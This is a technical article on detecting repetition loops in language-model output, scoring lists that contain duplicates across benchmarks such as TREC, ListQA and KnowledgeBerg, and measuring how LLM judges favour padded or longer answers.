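Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces Antidoom, a training method that needs a detector to find examples of loops. The detector looks for a section that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters.

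*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) combines a text search with an LLM judge. The search looks for any string of length 3 or more that occurs at least 20 times. GPT-4o then judges whether the text looks like the output of a malfunctioning model. Its instructions include the sentence "Text that is merely repetitive does not count."

| Rule | What it looks for | Example it misses |
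|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues, tight loop | 5–40 tokens, at least 3 times at the end | "48. Volans", "49. Volans" |
| Lazaridis and colleagues, soft loop | At least 4 identical lines in a row, ignoring markers | Entries that alternate A, B, A, B |
| Chen and Wang | At least 4 tokens, at least 5 times in a row, at least 60 tokens in total | A 10-token phrase repeated 5 times |
| Liquid AI | A section repeated at least 4 times over at least 60 characters | "48. Volans", "49. Volans" |
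| Ginart and colleagues | A string repeated at least 20 times, plus a GPT-4o verdict | One title repeated 14 times |

Suppose an answer ends by repeating a phrase of 10 tokens and 40 characters. The tight-loop rule flags it after three copies, Antidoom's rule after four, Chen and Wang's rule after six, and the string search after 20.

Line numbers are a bigger problem than the thresholds. The tight-loop rule, Chen and Wang's rule and Antidoom's rule all miss the Volans list because the number changes on each line. The soft-loop rule catches it by stripping the numbers, but it misses a list that alternates between two names. The tight-loop rule can catch that alternation at the end of the answer, but only if the list is unnumbered.

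The string search can find the repeated "Volans" despite the numbers between the copies if it doesn't require them to be adjacent. But it would then also flag almost any long English text, because "the" occurs more than 20 times, and the judge would have to filter out most of the false matches.

None of the exact-match rules would flag the list of sleep tips, even though three of its eight entries are repeats. They also miss a name that appears at number 12 and again at number 60. A model with a low loop rate can therefore still produce lists with duplicates.

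The rules can also flag acceptable text. For example, a program may end with four closing brackets on separate lines, which meets the soft-loop rule once the software normalises the spacing. Looser thresholds make false alarms more common. An early safeguard in *One Byte, One Token* was triggered by very short repeats and was active in 41% of generation steps, because repeats within 16 bytes are common in ordinary English and code.

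### How accurate the rules are

Lazaridis and colleagues tested two of these detectors against human judgement on 81 outputs. The reviewers saw the text and the definitions but not the detectors' results. They initially agreed on 69 outputs, and a third judgement settled the other 12. In the final labels, 44 outputs were repetitive and 37 were not.

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are really repetitive. Recall is the share of repetitive outputs that the detector flags. F1 combines the two:

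F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridis and colleagues | 36 | 8 | 5 | 0.878 | 0.818 | 0.847 |
| Antidoom | 26 | 18 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.591 | 0.732 |

Antidoom's detector was almost always right when it flagged an output, but it missed two in five of the repetitive ones. Twelve of its 18 misses were collapsed lists, and the other six were long repeated blocks of text. The other detector missed eight outputs, all with repeated blocks that were longer than 40 tokens or changed slightly each time, such as a list that the model kept restarting.

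Four of that detector's five false alarms came from lines in which the model was checking its work. Stripping and normalising these lines left them empty, so they counted as identical. Discarding empty entries, as in step 3 above, should prevent this error. The fifth false alarm was a long run of separator characters, which Antidoom's detector also flagged. The reviewers considered the run a fault, but not repetition.

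The researchers also gave the 81 texts to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed with the final human labels on 75, compared with 68 for their own detector. A strong language model given clear definitions can be a useful second check, although the test was small and mostly covered obvious forms of repetition.

The precision of 0.878 may not hold in everyday use, because the sample deliberately included many outputs that the detector had flagged, and more than half of the outputs were repetitive. If a model loops in 2% of 1,000 answers, the detector, with the same recall, finds 16 of the 20 loops. If it also wrongly flags 5 in every 37 clean answers, as it did in the sample, it adds about 132 false alarms, and only 11% of the flagged answers contain loops. The false-alarm rate on ordinary answers is probably lower, but the evaluator has to measure it by reading a random sample of both flagged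 and unflagged answers.

#### When detectors disagree

The two detectors gave very different results on another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Lazaridis and colleagues ran it on 400 prompts and applied both detectors to the answers. Antidoom's detector flagged 181 answers as looping (45%), and theirs flagged 74 (19%).

On the 81 Gemma outputs, Antidoom's detector had flagged 27 answers and the other detector 41. The two models probably loop in different ways. Gemma often produced numbered lists that collapsed, which Antidoom's rule misses. The Qwen prompts came from a collection designed to provoke loops in reasoning, where a model may repeat passages longer than the 40 tokens that the tight-loop rule allows. Nobody labelled the Qwen answers by hand, so it is unknown which detector's count is more accurate for them.

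Even together, the two detectors do not account for all the unfinished answers. Only 95 of the 400 answers ended with a natural stop. Of the other 305, at least 50 had no flag from either detector, even assuming that every flag fell on a different unfinished answer. Some of these may just have been long, and others may have been self-correction loops. *One Byte, One Token* reports that about half of the runaway outputs from its early models were endless reconsiderations with almost no repeated text. The stop reason should therefore be recorded alongside the loop verdict.

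Changing the thresholds of a single rule also changes the result. Chen and Wang recounted the loops in 1,780 generations under five versions of their rule. The loosest version, which required at least three copies and 30 tokens, found 309 loops, or 17% of generations. The strictest, which required at least ten copies and 150 tokens, found 169, or 9%. DRY, a repetition penalty, reduced the number of loops under every version, by 58% under the loosest and 47% under the strictest.

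The gap can be much larger when the rules measure different things. The 46% rate for the byte-level model in *One Byte, One Token* counts any repeated run of eight words or tokens. A stricter rule that counted loops or whole repeated sentences gave only 4–6%. A loop rate is hard to interpret without the rule and prompts used to measure it, and two models should be compared under the same rule.

### Measuring repetition across a whole text

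Some measures score how repetitive a text is without identifying a particular loop. One of the simplest is distinct-n, the number of different n-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of n-word sequences. For n = 2, this is 1 minus the rep-2 score that Li and colleagues used.

Without line numbers, the list Lyra, Vela, Volans, Volans, Volans, Volans has five two-word sequences: "Lyra Vela", "Vela Volans" and three copies of "Volans Volans". Only three different sequences appear among the five, so distinct-2 is 3/5 = 0.6.

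With the line numbers left in, the text begins "1. Lyra 2. Vela 3. Volans 4. Volans". If each number counts as a word, all 11 two-word sequences are different, so distinct-2 is 1.0. The score shows no repetition, although four of the six entries are the same.

A compression ratio also measures repetition. Compression software stores a repeated passage as a short reference to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. In one common method, according to Ginart and colleagues, a new token takes log₂ V + 1 bits, where V is the vocabulary size, and a repeated passage of L tokens, found D tokens back, takes log₂ L + log₂ D + 1 bits. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a new token takes about 18 bits, so 32 new tokens take about 576. If those 32 tokens repeat a passage 64 tokens back, they take only 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 bits. A changing line number breaks up the repeated passage, so a collapsed list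 compresses less well than a tight loop.

*LoopGuard* uses both kinds of measure to detect loops during generation. Fewer than 20% of the tokens must be distinct, and the compressed text must be less than 12% of its original size. The repetition must also persist for several steps, so a brief repeat doesn't count. These settings suit long texts that have collapsed completely. In the constellation list, 48 of the 88 names (55%) are distinct, so a 20% threshold applied to the names wouldn't flag it.

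Another approach is to check whether the text has stopped introducing new words. *EMO* (2026), a method for improving a model's answers while it runs, combines a search for exact cycles of 10 to 30 tokens with a check on new tokens. After 4,000 tokens, the new-token check stops generation if the rate of new tokens has fallen below 10% of an earlier baseline in each of the last three 200-token windows. The detector caught 97% of the degenerate outputs in a calibration set and flagged none of the normal ones. Results on new data may be worse. The new-token check could not have caught the constellation loops, because those runs stopped at 1,536 tokens.

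*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models made smaller by removing parts, measures how much of a text a repeated passage covers. For each length from 4 to 16 tokens, the software finds the most frequent sequence and the most common distance between its copies. It treats the passage between two copies at that distance as the likely unit of the loop, then calculates how much of the text that unit covers. If the highest coverage across these lengths reaches a set threshold, the text counts as degenerate. The distance between copies gives the loop's length, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

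These scores are useful for comparing large numbers of texts, but they don't show which entries in a list are duplicates. The scores also depend on length, because common words recur more often in longer texts. A fair comparison requires texts of similar length, with the line numbers removed.

### How many runs a loop rate needs

Random sampling can produce a loop in one run and a clean answer in the next, so a single run is weak evidence of how often a model loops. The table uses the earlier formula, (1 − r)ⁿ, to give the probability of n clean runs in a row at several loop rates r, assuming that the runs are independent.

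| True loop rate | No loop in 3 runs | No loop in 10 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

*One Byte, One Token* reports loops in two of ten runs of the original Qwen model but in none of three. These results don't contradict each other. Three clean runs are compatible with loop rates as high as 63%, since a model that loops that often still produces them about once in 20 attempts. Two loops in ten runs also leave the rate uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 56%. The developers recommend doing at least ten runs and reporting how often the repetition occurs.

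Ten runs can reveal a common fault, but they are too few to show that a repair worked. On a set of English inputs, the byte-level model repeated itself in two of ten runs before further training and in one of ten afterwards. If the true rate had stayed at 20%, there would still have been a 38% chance of seeing repetition in at most one of ten runs. An evaluator needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level.

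A detector that misses some loops needs more runs to find one. If 20% of runs loop and the detector catches 82% of those with no false alarms, it flags about 16% of runs. The chance that it flags none of ten runs is then 17%, compared with 11% for a detector that catches every loop.

Running the same prompt more times is also no substitute for testing more prompts, because the extra runs show only how the model handles that one request, even when random sampling makes the answers differ. In the tests by Lazaridis and colleagues, E4B looped in 18 of 96 runs before they edited its weights and in 2 of 96 afterwards. Treating the runs as independent gave a 95% interval of 8 to 25 percentage points for the reduction. But the 96 runs came from only six prompts. When the researchers also allowed for variation between prompts, the interval widened to between −2 and 49 points, so it no longer ruled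 out that the edit had no effect on prompts of this kind.

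## Scoring a list that contains repeats

To give a list a single score, an evaluator who has counted the repeats must still decide how much to deduct for them. The constellation answer has 40 surplus lines, but also 48 different names that a user could still use. Benchmarks differ in the size of this deduction, and the choice can change which of two models scores higher.

### Precision, recall and F1

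Three counts are enough to score a list against an answer key. D is the number of different correct items in the list, N is the total number of entries in the list, and S is the number of items in the key.

precision = D / N

recall = D / S

F1 combines the two as it did for the loop detectors. Here the formula simplifies to:

F1 = 2D / (N + S)

Precision is the share of entries that give the user a new correct item. Recall is the share of the key that the answer contains, which is the same as coverage when the user wants the whole set. A repeated or wrong entry lowers precision and leaves recall unchanged, so F1 falls.

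D must count each item only once. A grader who checks only whether each line of the constellation list names a real constellation will mark all 88 lines correct, including the repeats. This method can even push recall above 100%. If the model had kept writing Volans up to line 100, the grader would have counted 100 correct entries against a key of 88, a recall of 114%.

### What the surplus lines cost

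If we again assume that the first 48 names are all different and correct, D is 48 and S is 88. N depends on the scoring policy.

Under **duplicates-as-errors**, each copy after the first counts as a wrong item, so N stays at 88. Under **deduplicate-then-score**, the evaluator removes the 40 repeats before scoring, so N drops to 48.

| Marking | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry by entry | 100% | 100% | 100% |
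| Duplicates-as-errors | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Deduplicate-then-score | 100% | 54.5% | 70.6% |

The last two rows have the same recall, because repeating Volans doesn't add a constellation, but they differ in precision. That difference can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model lists 60 constellations and then repeats the last one 28 times, while another lists 50 and stops. With deduplication, the first model has the higher F1, at 81.1% to 72.5%. If repeats count as errors, its F1 falls to 68.2%, below the second model's.

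### Repeating, stopping and inventing

The constellation answer can be compared with two others that contain the same 48 correct names. One ends after those 48, and the other adds 40 different invented names to reach 88.

| After 48 correct names, the model… | F1, duplicates-as-errors | F1, deduplicate-then-score |
|---|---|---|
| repeats one of them 40 times | 54.5% | 70.6% |
| stops | 70.6% | 70.6% |
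| adds 40 invented names | 54.5% | 54.5% |

Counting duplicates as errors gives the model that repeated names the same score as the model that invented them. Removing duplicates before scoring gives it the same score as the model that stopped. Neither policy gives all three models different scores, although most users would probably find invented names worse than repeats. A reader who doesn't know the constellations can still see that a repeated line is useless, but may believe an invented name.

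An evaluator can separate the three answers by giving repeats their own weight, w. If E is the number of wrong entries and R the number of repeats, then:

F1 = 2D / (D + E + w × R + S)

Setting w to 0 gives deduplicate-then-score, and setting it to 1 gives duplicates-as-errors. At w = 0.5 the repeater scores 61.5%, between its scores under those two methods. The value 0.5 is a judgement call, so anyone who uses a weight like this should publish it with the results.

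A weight above 1 is risky because it can reward a model for replacing repeats with inventions. At w = 2, the repeater falls to 44.4% while the inventor stays at 54.5%. The problem is worse if nobody checks the facts. If a grader then gives one point for each different name and takes one off for each repeat, the repeater gets 8 points, the honest stopper 48 and the inventor 88. Models do swap repeats for inventions in practice, since Ivgi and colleagues found that larger ones repeated less but invented more.

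F1 can also reward guessing. Another guess raises the expected score if its chance of being correct is greater than D / (N + S), which is half the current F1. For the model that stopped at 48 names, this threshold is 35%. Adding 40 guesses, 15 of them correct, would have raised its score from 70.6% to 71.6% but put 25 false names in the list.

### Choosing a policy

Deduplicate-then-score suits a test of what a model knows, or a system in which software removes duplicates before anyone sees the list. If a program is collecting constellation names for a database, the repeated lines only waste some computing time.

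Counting duplicates as errors is better when people will read the list as the model wrote it. A user who asked for 88 names and got 48 different ones plus repeats has to find and delete the repeats, much as they would easily spotted wrong entries. It is also safer when developers use the score to train a model or choose between versions, because under deduplication a version that fills half its answer with repeats of Volans can tie with one that stops instead of repeating.

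An evaluator should handle repeats the same way throughout a comparison. Two published F1 scores are not comparable if one evaluation removed repeats and the other penalised them.

### How benchmarks treat repeats

Counting repeats as errors goes back to the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The question-answering systems in its early evaluations searched news articles, so they could find the same answer in several documents. NIST's *TREC 2001 QA Track*, a slide on that year's tasks, lists detecting such repetition as a requirement for list questions.

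TREC 2003 was the first large-scale evaluation of list questions, and TREC 2004 kept its scoring rules. Voorhees describes them in *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. Human assessors read each system's whole list and marked the correct answers. When several answers were equivalent, the assessors arbitrarily chose one to count as distinct. Precision was the number of correct, distinct answers divided by the total number of answers the system returned, so each repeat lowered it as much as a wrong answer did.

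Fifteen pairs of submissions contained identical lists, and in one pair the assessors judged seven questions differently. These differences mostly cancelled out when TREC averaged F1 over 55 questions, and no pair's averages differed by more than 0.006.

#### ListQA

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, present a benchmark of 9,045 factual questions, each with 3 to 10 items in its key. Their main score, LLM-Judge-F1, comes from four steps:

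1. Software extracts the numbered entries from the model's answer.
2. It pairs entries with items in the key so that the total word overlap is as large as possible. Each entry can have only one partner, and so can each item in the key.
3. An LLM judge decides whether each pair matches in meaning.
4. Entries without a partner count as wrong.

The one-to-one pairing makes repeats count as errors. One question asks which films won South Africa's Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The answer key is *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. A model named three of these and added *Wonderlus*, which was only nominated, so its F1 was 75%. If it had repeated *Gaia* instead of adding *Wonderlus*, it would also have scored 75%, because the second *Gaia* would have been matched with the wrong film or with none.

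Other ListQA measures can fail to detect the same fault. Relaxed-Precision is calculated by checking each entry against the key separately and, as Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe it, has no limit on how often an item can match. A list with *Gaia* on all four lines would therefore score 100% on Relaxed-Precision. It would also score 100% on Format-Correctness, because it has at least three entries in the right layout. Only the recall measure and the one-to-one F1 would show the problem, because both would be 25%.

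The benchmark is also a poor test of collapsed lists like the constellation answer. Half of its answer keys have four items or fewer, and the prompt sets a limit of ten.

#### KnowledgeBerg

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tests longer lists, with 1,183 questions about complete sets of up to 161 items. The paper's opening example relies on the 88 constellations. The benchmark's scoring software removes repeats from both the answer key and the model's answer while splitting them into items, so an answer that listed Volans 40 times would score the same as one that listed it once.

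Copies that differ in wording, case or final punctuation can still lower the score, so it depends partly on how uniformly the model repeats itself. The software removes repeats before it changes the text to lower case and strips final punctuation, so it keeps both "Volans" and "volans." It then matches each item in the key to at most one entry, which leaves the second copy without a match. An LLM judge may also accept "Piscis Volans" as another name for Volans, but the key still allows only one match. If all 40 surplus lines were different versions of the name, F1 would fall from 70.6% to 54.5%.

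Zhang and colleagues tested how much of a set a model can produce, and deduplication is reasonable for that. But it can hide loops, which their greedy decoding and limit of 10,240 tokens make more likely. Most of an answer could be one repeated name without lowering the score.

#### GISA

*GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 373 questions to test AI systems that search the web. Some answers are unordered sets and others are ordered lists. For the ordered lists, the researchers considered rank-biased overlap, which compares the top of two rankings at successive depths. They rejected it because it can't properly handle duplicate items, which the tested systems sometimes produced.

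Instead they report F1 for the content and a separate score for the order:

order score = 2M / T

M is the number of matching items and T is the total number of items in the two lists combined. To find M, the software finds the longest run of consecutive items that the two lists share, then searches the parts before and after it in the same way. Repeats lower the order score because they increase T.

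When a repeat comes early in an ordered list, the score depends heavily on how entries are matched. Suppose a user asks for the four inner planets in order from the Sun, and the model answers Mercury, Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars. GISA's method finds the run of four correct planets, so the order score is 8/9, or 89%. ListQA's score for ordered lists compares entries position by position. The extra Mercury pushes every later planet down one place, so only the first entry matches and F1 drops to 22%. Position matching suits a ranking in which each place number has to be correct, but it penalises one repeat far too heavily in most other ordered lists.

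GISA also reports exact match, which is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for anything else, so a single extra line reduces the score to 0. Claude 4.5 Sonnet with thinking averaged an F1 of 59% on the ordered lists but matched only 23% of them exactly.

### Values that should appear more than once

Under either policy, the evaluator can mark down a correct list by choosing the wrong unit. In a numbered list of U.S. presidencies, the item is the number together with the name, so Grover Cleveland's two entries are different items. The evaluator must therefore keep the numbers, although stripping them was right for the constellations.

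If the evaluator strips the numbers from a list of the 47 US presidencies and then removes repeats, 45 names remain. A correct answer then has a recall of only 95.7% against a key of 47. Removing the repeats from the key as well restores the score to 100%, but a model that leaves out Cleveland's second term also gets 100%.

Some ListQA questions have correct answers in which values recur. One asks for the award, recipient and result of each Best Stunts nomination that *John Wick: Chapter 4* received. The film is the recipient in three of the four correct entries, and two results are "Won", but no entry is a repeat because each is for a different award. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran join the award, recipient and result into one entry before scoring, so the recurring values are not counted as repeats.

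Tables work in the same way. GISA includes a request for a table of all South Korean presidents that shows whether each one declared martial law. The yes-or-no column has to repeat values, so it makes sense to count duplicate rows instead. Rows can also share a value in the column used to sort them, so Zhu and colleagues specify further columns to break ties until only one order is possible.

Some answers leave out the detail that would tell the items apart. Asked for the winners of the men's football World Cup from 1994 to 2006, a model may write only Brazil, France, Brazil and Italy. The evaluator can then give credit for each name as many times as it occurs in the key:

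D = sum over all names of min(copies in the answer, copies in the key)

Brazil counts twice here because it won in 1994 and 2002, but a third Brazil would be a repeat. The same formula credits only one of the 41 copies of Volans. One-to-one matching has the same effect, as long as the key still lists Brazil twice.

### Items with more than one name

A scorer that accepts alternative names must also use them to find repeats. If it compares each entry with the key separately, it counts both Volans and Piscis Volans as correct and gives the answer credit twice for one constellation. One-to-one matching between entries and key items prevents this.

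The judge's instructions also need to specify how much variation in names to accept. ListQA's instructions give "NE Patriots" as a correct form of "New England Patriots". Zhang and colleagues tell their judge to accept abbreviations, translations and common names, but to reject different entities with similar names and any uncertain match. This strictness keeps Hydrus from counting as Hydra, but it can also make an unusual name for a real constellation look invented.

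ListQA pairs items by word overlap. An alternative name may share no words with the official one, so the software could pair it with the wrong item before it reaches the judge. This seems to be rare. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked the pairing step and found that it was correct 99.7% of the time, and that matching by embeddings instead changed the overall scores by less than 0.002.

An entry may contain several names, as when a model writes "Virgo, Volans and Vulpecula" on one line and "Volans" on the next. Under ListQA's instructions, a line that adds wrong names to a correct one is incorrect. For lists in general, it is better to split a line with several names into separate items before scoring, so that the scorer can credit Virgo and Vulpecula and recognise the second Volans as a repeat.

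### Lists without an answer key

Many requests have no complete set of correct answers. For example, no one can list every good tip for better sleep, so S is unknown and recall can't be calculated. ListQA avoids this problem by leaving out subjective questions, such as which are the ten best vegan restaurants in New York.

If the user asked for a certain number of items, that number can take the place of S:

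coverage = different acceptable items / items requested

The earlier list of eight sleep tips contained only five different ones, so its coverage is 62.5% if all five are good advice. The near-duplicates have to be grouped first, and then a person or an LLM judge has to decide what is acceptable.

When the user didn't ask for a specific number of items, the evaluator can build a provisional key from the answers of several models. TREC similarly built the key for its factual list questions by combining the correct answers from all the systems with those the assessor had found while writing the question. A model's recall then depends on that pool, so adding another model to the evaluation can lower the recall of the others.

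TREC also had a way to charge for repetition without identifying the repeats. Each series of questions ended with a request for other interesting facts about the topic. The assessor read all the answers, made a list of facts and marked some of them as vital. A fact counted at most once per answer, however often the system repeated it. Voorhees explains that nobody could count every concept in an answer, so TREC used length to approximate precision. Each matched fact earned an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. Beyond the total allowance, precision fell as the answer grew:

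precision = 1 − (length − allowance) / length

TREC combined this with recall over the vital facts, which counted three times as much:

F = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

Suppose an answer gives four of five vital facts in 400 characters. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F score is 0.82. Repeating the whole answer once doubles its length and lowers precision to 0.5, but F drops only to 0.75. With ten copies, F is 0.47. A few repeats therefore have little effect on the score, and useful explanations that exceed the length allowance also lower it. The measure works best as a rough check when finding the repeats one by one would take too long.

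### Requests for the wrong number of items

Sometimes the user asks for more items than exist, as in the prompt about 25 colours in the Olympic rings. The denominator for recall should then be five. If the evaluator uses 25, a model that names the five colours and stops gets a recall of 20% and an F1 of 33%, and no honest answer can score higher. In general, S should be the smaller of the number requested and the number that exist.

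The same rule covers requests for only part of a set. NIST's *List Task*, a page about the 2001 evaluation, gives the example "What are 9 novels written by John Updike?" Updike wrote more than nine, so any nine different ones make a complete answer. Systems could return no more items than requested, so they could not raise their recall by adding extras.

Format rules can encourage padding too. ListQA gives a Format-Correctness score of zero to any answer with fewer than three entries. One model gave two correct entries in the right layout for a question with four answers and still scored zero for format. The minimum makes sense in ListQA because every answer key has at least three items. If an evaluator applied the same rule to questions with only one or two correct answers, the model would have to repeat or invent something to pass.

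A model that can detect that it has no more items to give should ideally tell the user. For questions with a single answer, TREC allowed systems to return "NIL" when the documents contained no answer, and this was correct for 22 of the 230 questions. ListQA gives no similar credit for recognising missing knowledge. An evaluator can add a yes-or-no mark for whether a short answer states that it is complete or that the model doesn't know the rest.

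### Answers that loop until the length limit

With duplicates-as-errors, the score of an endless loop depends on how long the software lets it run. Suppose a model lists ten of the 14 episodes of *Firefly* and then repeats the last one until it reaches the output limit. F1 is 17.5% if the limit allows 100 lines and 4.8% if it allows 400. Deduplication gives 83.3% in both cases, but it hides the fact that the answer never ended.

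The evaluator should therefore use the same length limit for every model in a comparison and publish it. When an answer reaches the limit, its last entry is often a fragment, such as "The Mess", so the evaluator should discard that entry before looking for invented items.

If a run reaches the limit before the list begins, precision is 0/0, which is undefined. The simplified F1 formula still gives a score of 2 × 0 / (0 + S) = 0.

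### What to report beside the score

No single score can tell a reader whether a model repeated itself, invented items or stopped early. Four further figures can:

- **Coverage:** the share of the requested or correct items that appear at least once.
- **Duplicate share:** repeats divided by all entries.
- **Invented share:** false entries that are new to the list, divided by all entries.
- **Natural stops:** the share of runs that end because the model emits its end token.

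All three constellation answers have a coverage of 55%. The repeater has a duplicate share of 45% and no inventions, the inventor has no duplicates and 45% inventions, and the model that stopped has neither duplicates nor inventions.

If a model repeats an invented item, the first copy belongs in the invented share and the later ones in the duplicate share. Suppose a model lists ten real *Firefly* episodes and then one made-up title ten times. Of the 20 entries, one counts as invented and nine as duplicates. The scoring policies also give different results here, with an F1 of 80% after deduplication and 58.8% if repeats count as errors.

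An entry that matches nothing in the key may still be correct, because the key may be incomplete. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran built each of their keys from a single Wikipedia table and did not check other sources for missing items. They warn that a model can lose credit for a correct item that the table leaves out. Checking a sample of the unmatched entries by hand shows roughly how many are false. An incomplete key doesn't affect the duplicate share, which comes from comparing the entries with each other.

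Lazaridis and colleagues reported coverage and natural stops as well as loop counts. In one model, Gemma 4 E2B, their edit reduced loops from 6 to 1 in 96 answers to new tests, but average coverage on lists with a known set of answers fell from 79.5% to 69.5%, and natural stops fell from 90.6% to 78.1%. They call this result a trade-off.

All these figures should be averaged over lists rather than computed from pooled entries, because one very long, repetitive answer can dominate a pooled figure. For example, if nine lists have 20 entries each and no repeats, and a tenth has 20 distinct entries followed by 380 repeats, the pooled duplicate share is 66%, while the average over the ten lists is 9.5%. Ten slightly repetitive lists could produce the same average, so the report should also give the share of lists that contain any repeats, which here is one in ten.

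## Why graders can mistake repetition for thoroughness

The scores in the previous section penalise only the repeats that someone has found. Many graders, whether people or LLM judges, never count the items. They read the whole answer and give it one mark, or pick the better of two answers. An answer full of repeats can then win because it looks more complete.

### Easy to see, hard to check

A grader can see at a glance how long an answer is, how many items it has and whether the layout is neat. Finding repeats takes more work, because the grader has to compare each item with all the earlier ones, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the list. A grader short of time or attention may therefore judge completeness by length, item count and layout.

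This explanation is plausible, but researchers have measured only parts of it, such as the effect of layout. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five LLM judges 50 pairs of answers, each pair in both orders. The two answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown headings, bullet points and bold type. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, four judges scored between 0.40 and 0.76, and the fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.10. Two human readers who saw 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

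The preference was generally strongest on technical and factual questions, which often call for lists. A collapsed list keeps its numbering and line breaks, so it keeps any advantage that comes from layout. But the experiment shows only that layout affects the verdict, not that the judges took it as a sign of completeness.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, come closer to testing that link. They added redundant but fluent text to one of two summaries and asked five small open models which was better. When the judges gave a verdict directly, the padding moved 4–11% of outcomes towards the padded summary. When the prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, fluency and even conciseness first, the shift grew to 9–14%. When they had to write down quoted evidence before scoring, it was at most 2%.

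The researchers had suspected that judges reward length and then justify the choice by calling it "detail". The judges' explanations fit this, with 30% to 55% matching the padding cue for direct verdicts and 48% to 70% with the list of criteria. However, a judge's explanation doesn't prove what caused its verdict, and the study gives no confidence intervals.

None of these studies measured the effect of item count separately from length. The idea that graders miss repeats because there are too many pairs to compare is also still a conjecture. Sileo's experiments give it some indirect support, since Llama 3 8B made mistakes even when asked whether a particular number was in a long list.

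### The repetitive-list test

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first clear demonstration that repeated list items can lead a judge to favour an answer. The researchers took 23 model answers containing numbered lists, written in response to MT-bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then inserted the reworded list before the original. A five-item list became a ten-item list whose first five items had the same content as the last five.

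Applied to a short list of sleep tips, the method would produce something like this:

> 1. Skip coffee late in the day
> 2. Make sure your bedroom is dark
> 3. Avoid caffeine in the evening
> 4. Keep the bedroom dark

Each judge compared the padded answer with the original. It failed if it preferred the padded one.

| Judge | Failure rate | Failures out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 91.3% | 21 |
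| GPT-3.5 | 91.3% | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 8.7% | 2 |

The researchers also gave the judges pairs of identical answers, which the judges always called a tie. So they could recognise equal answers when the wording matched, but two of the judges nearly always preferred the version that gave every item twice.

The test had only 23 cases, so GPT-4's two failures are compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to 28%. A tie also counted as a pass, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 rated the padded answers lower than the originals. It may have rated many of them equal, although a user would have to read everything twice.

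The order of the answers could also have raised or lowered the failure rates of Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5, depending on where the padded answer stood. When Zheng and colleagues had the judges compare pairs of similar answers, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 50%. The padding also increased both length and item count, so the test can't show which influenced the judges.

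Developers have since replaced all three judges. The test is still useful because it is easy to repeat, but its failure rates are weak evidence about judges in use today.

### Measured preferences for length

Soumik also measured how much five newer judges favoured longer answers, in experiments run between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add detail and elaboration but no new facts. The judges could choose either version or call a tie, and Soumik treated a tie as the correct verdict.

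The score for each judge is:

verbosity bias = P(prefers the longer answer) − P(prefers the shorter answer)

The score runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the shorter answer, to +1, for one that always picks the longer. A judge that picked the longer answer in 60% of pairs, picked the shorter in 20% and called the rest ties would score +0.40. A score of 0 can mean that the judge called every pair a tie or that it picked long and short answers equally often.

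A judge may prefer longer answers because they contain more content. To separate this from a preference for length itself, Soumik made another 25 pairs by using software to cut full answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. This time the longer version did contain more. The table shows both results, along with the verbosity bias under two more elaborate prompts. Under the first, the judge was told to reason step by step. Under the second, it also marked five criteria, including completeness, and compared each pair in both orders.

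| Judge | Bias, simple prompt | Bias, step by step | Bias, combined prompt | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

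With the simple prompt, the Llama and Gemini judges favoured padded answers, GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answers. Out of 50 pairs, Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than it chose the shorter, and Claude chose the shorter in six more than it chose the longer. A difference of six pairs could be chance unless the judge called most of the pairs ties, but the differences for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be chance.

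The columns for the other prompts show that a judge's preference for length can change with the prompt. GPT-4o went from neutral to clearly favouring longer answers, and Claude's score changed sign. Tapwal and colleagues found something similar with their list of criteria, which also included completeness.

The combined prompt nevertheless improved Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-bench questions, from 58% to 69.5%. A developer who chose it for that reason could end up with a judge that favoured padding more, so overall agreement with people is a poor check for this fault.

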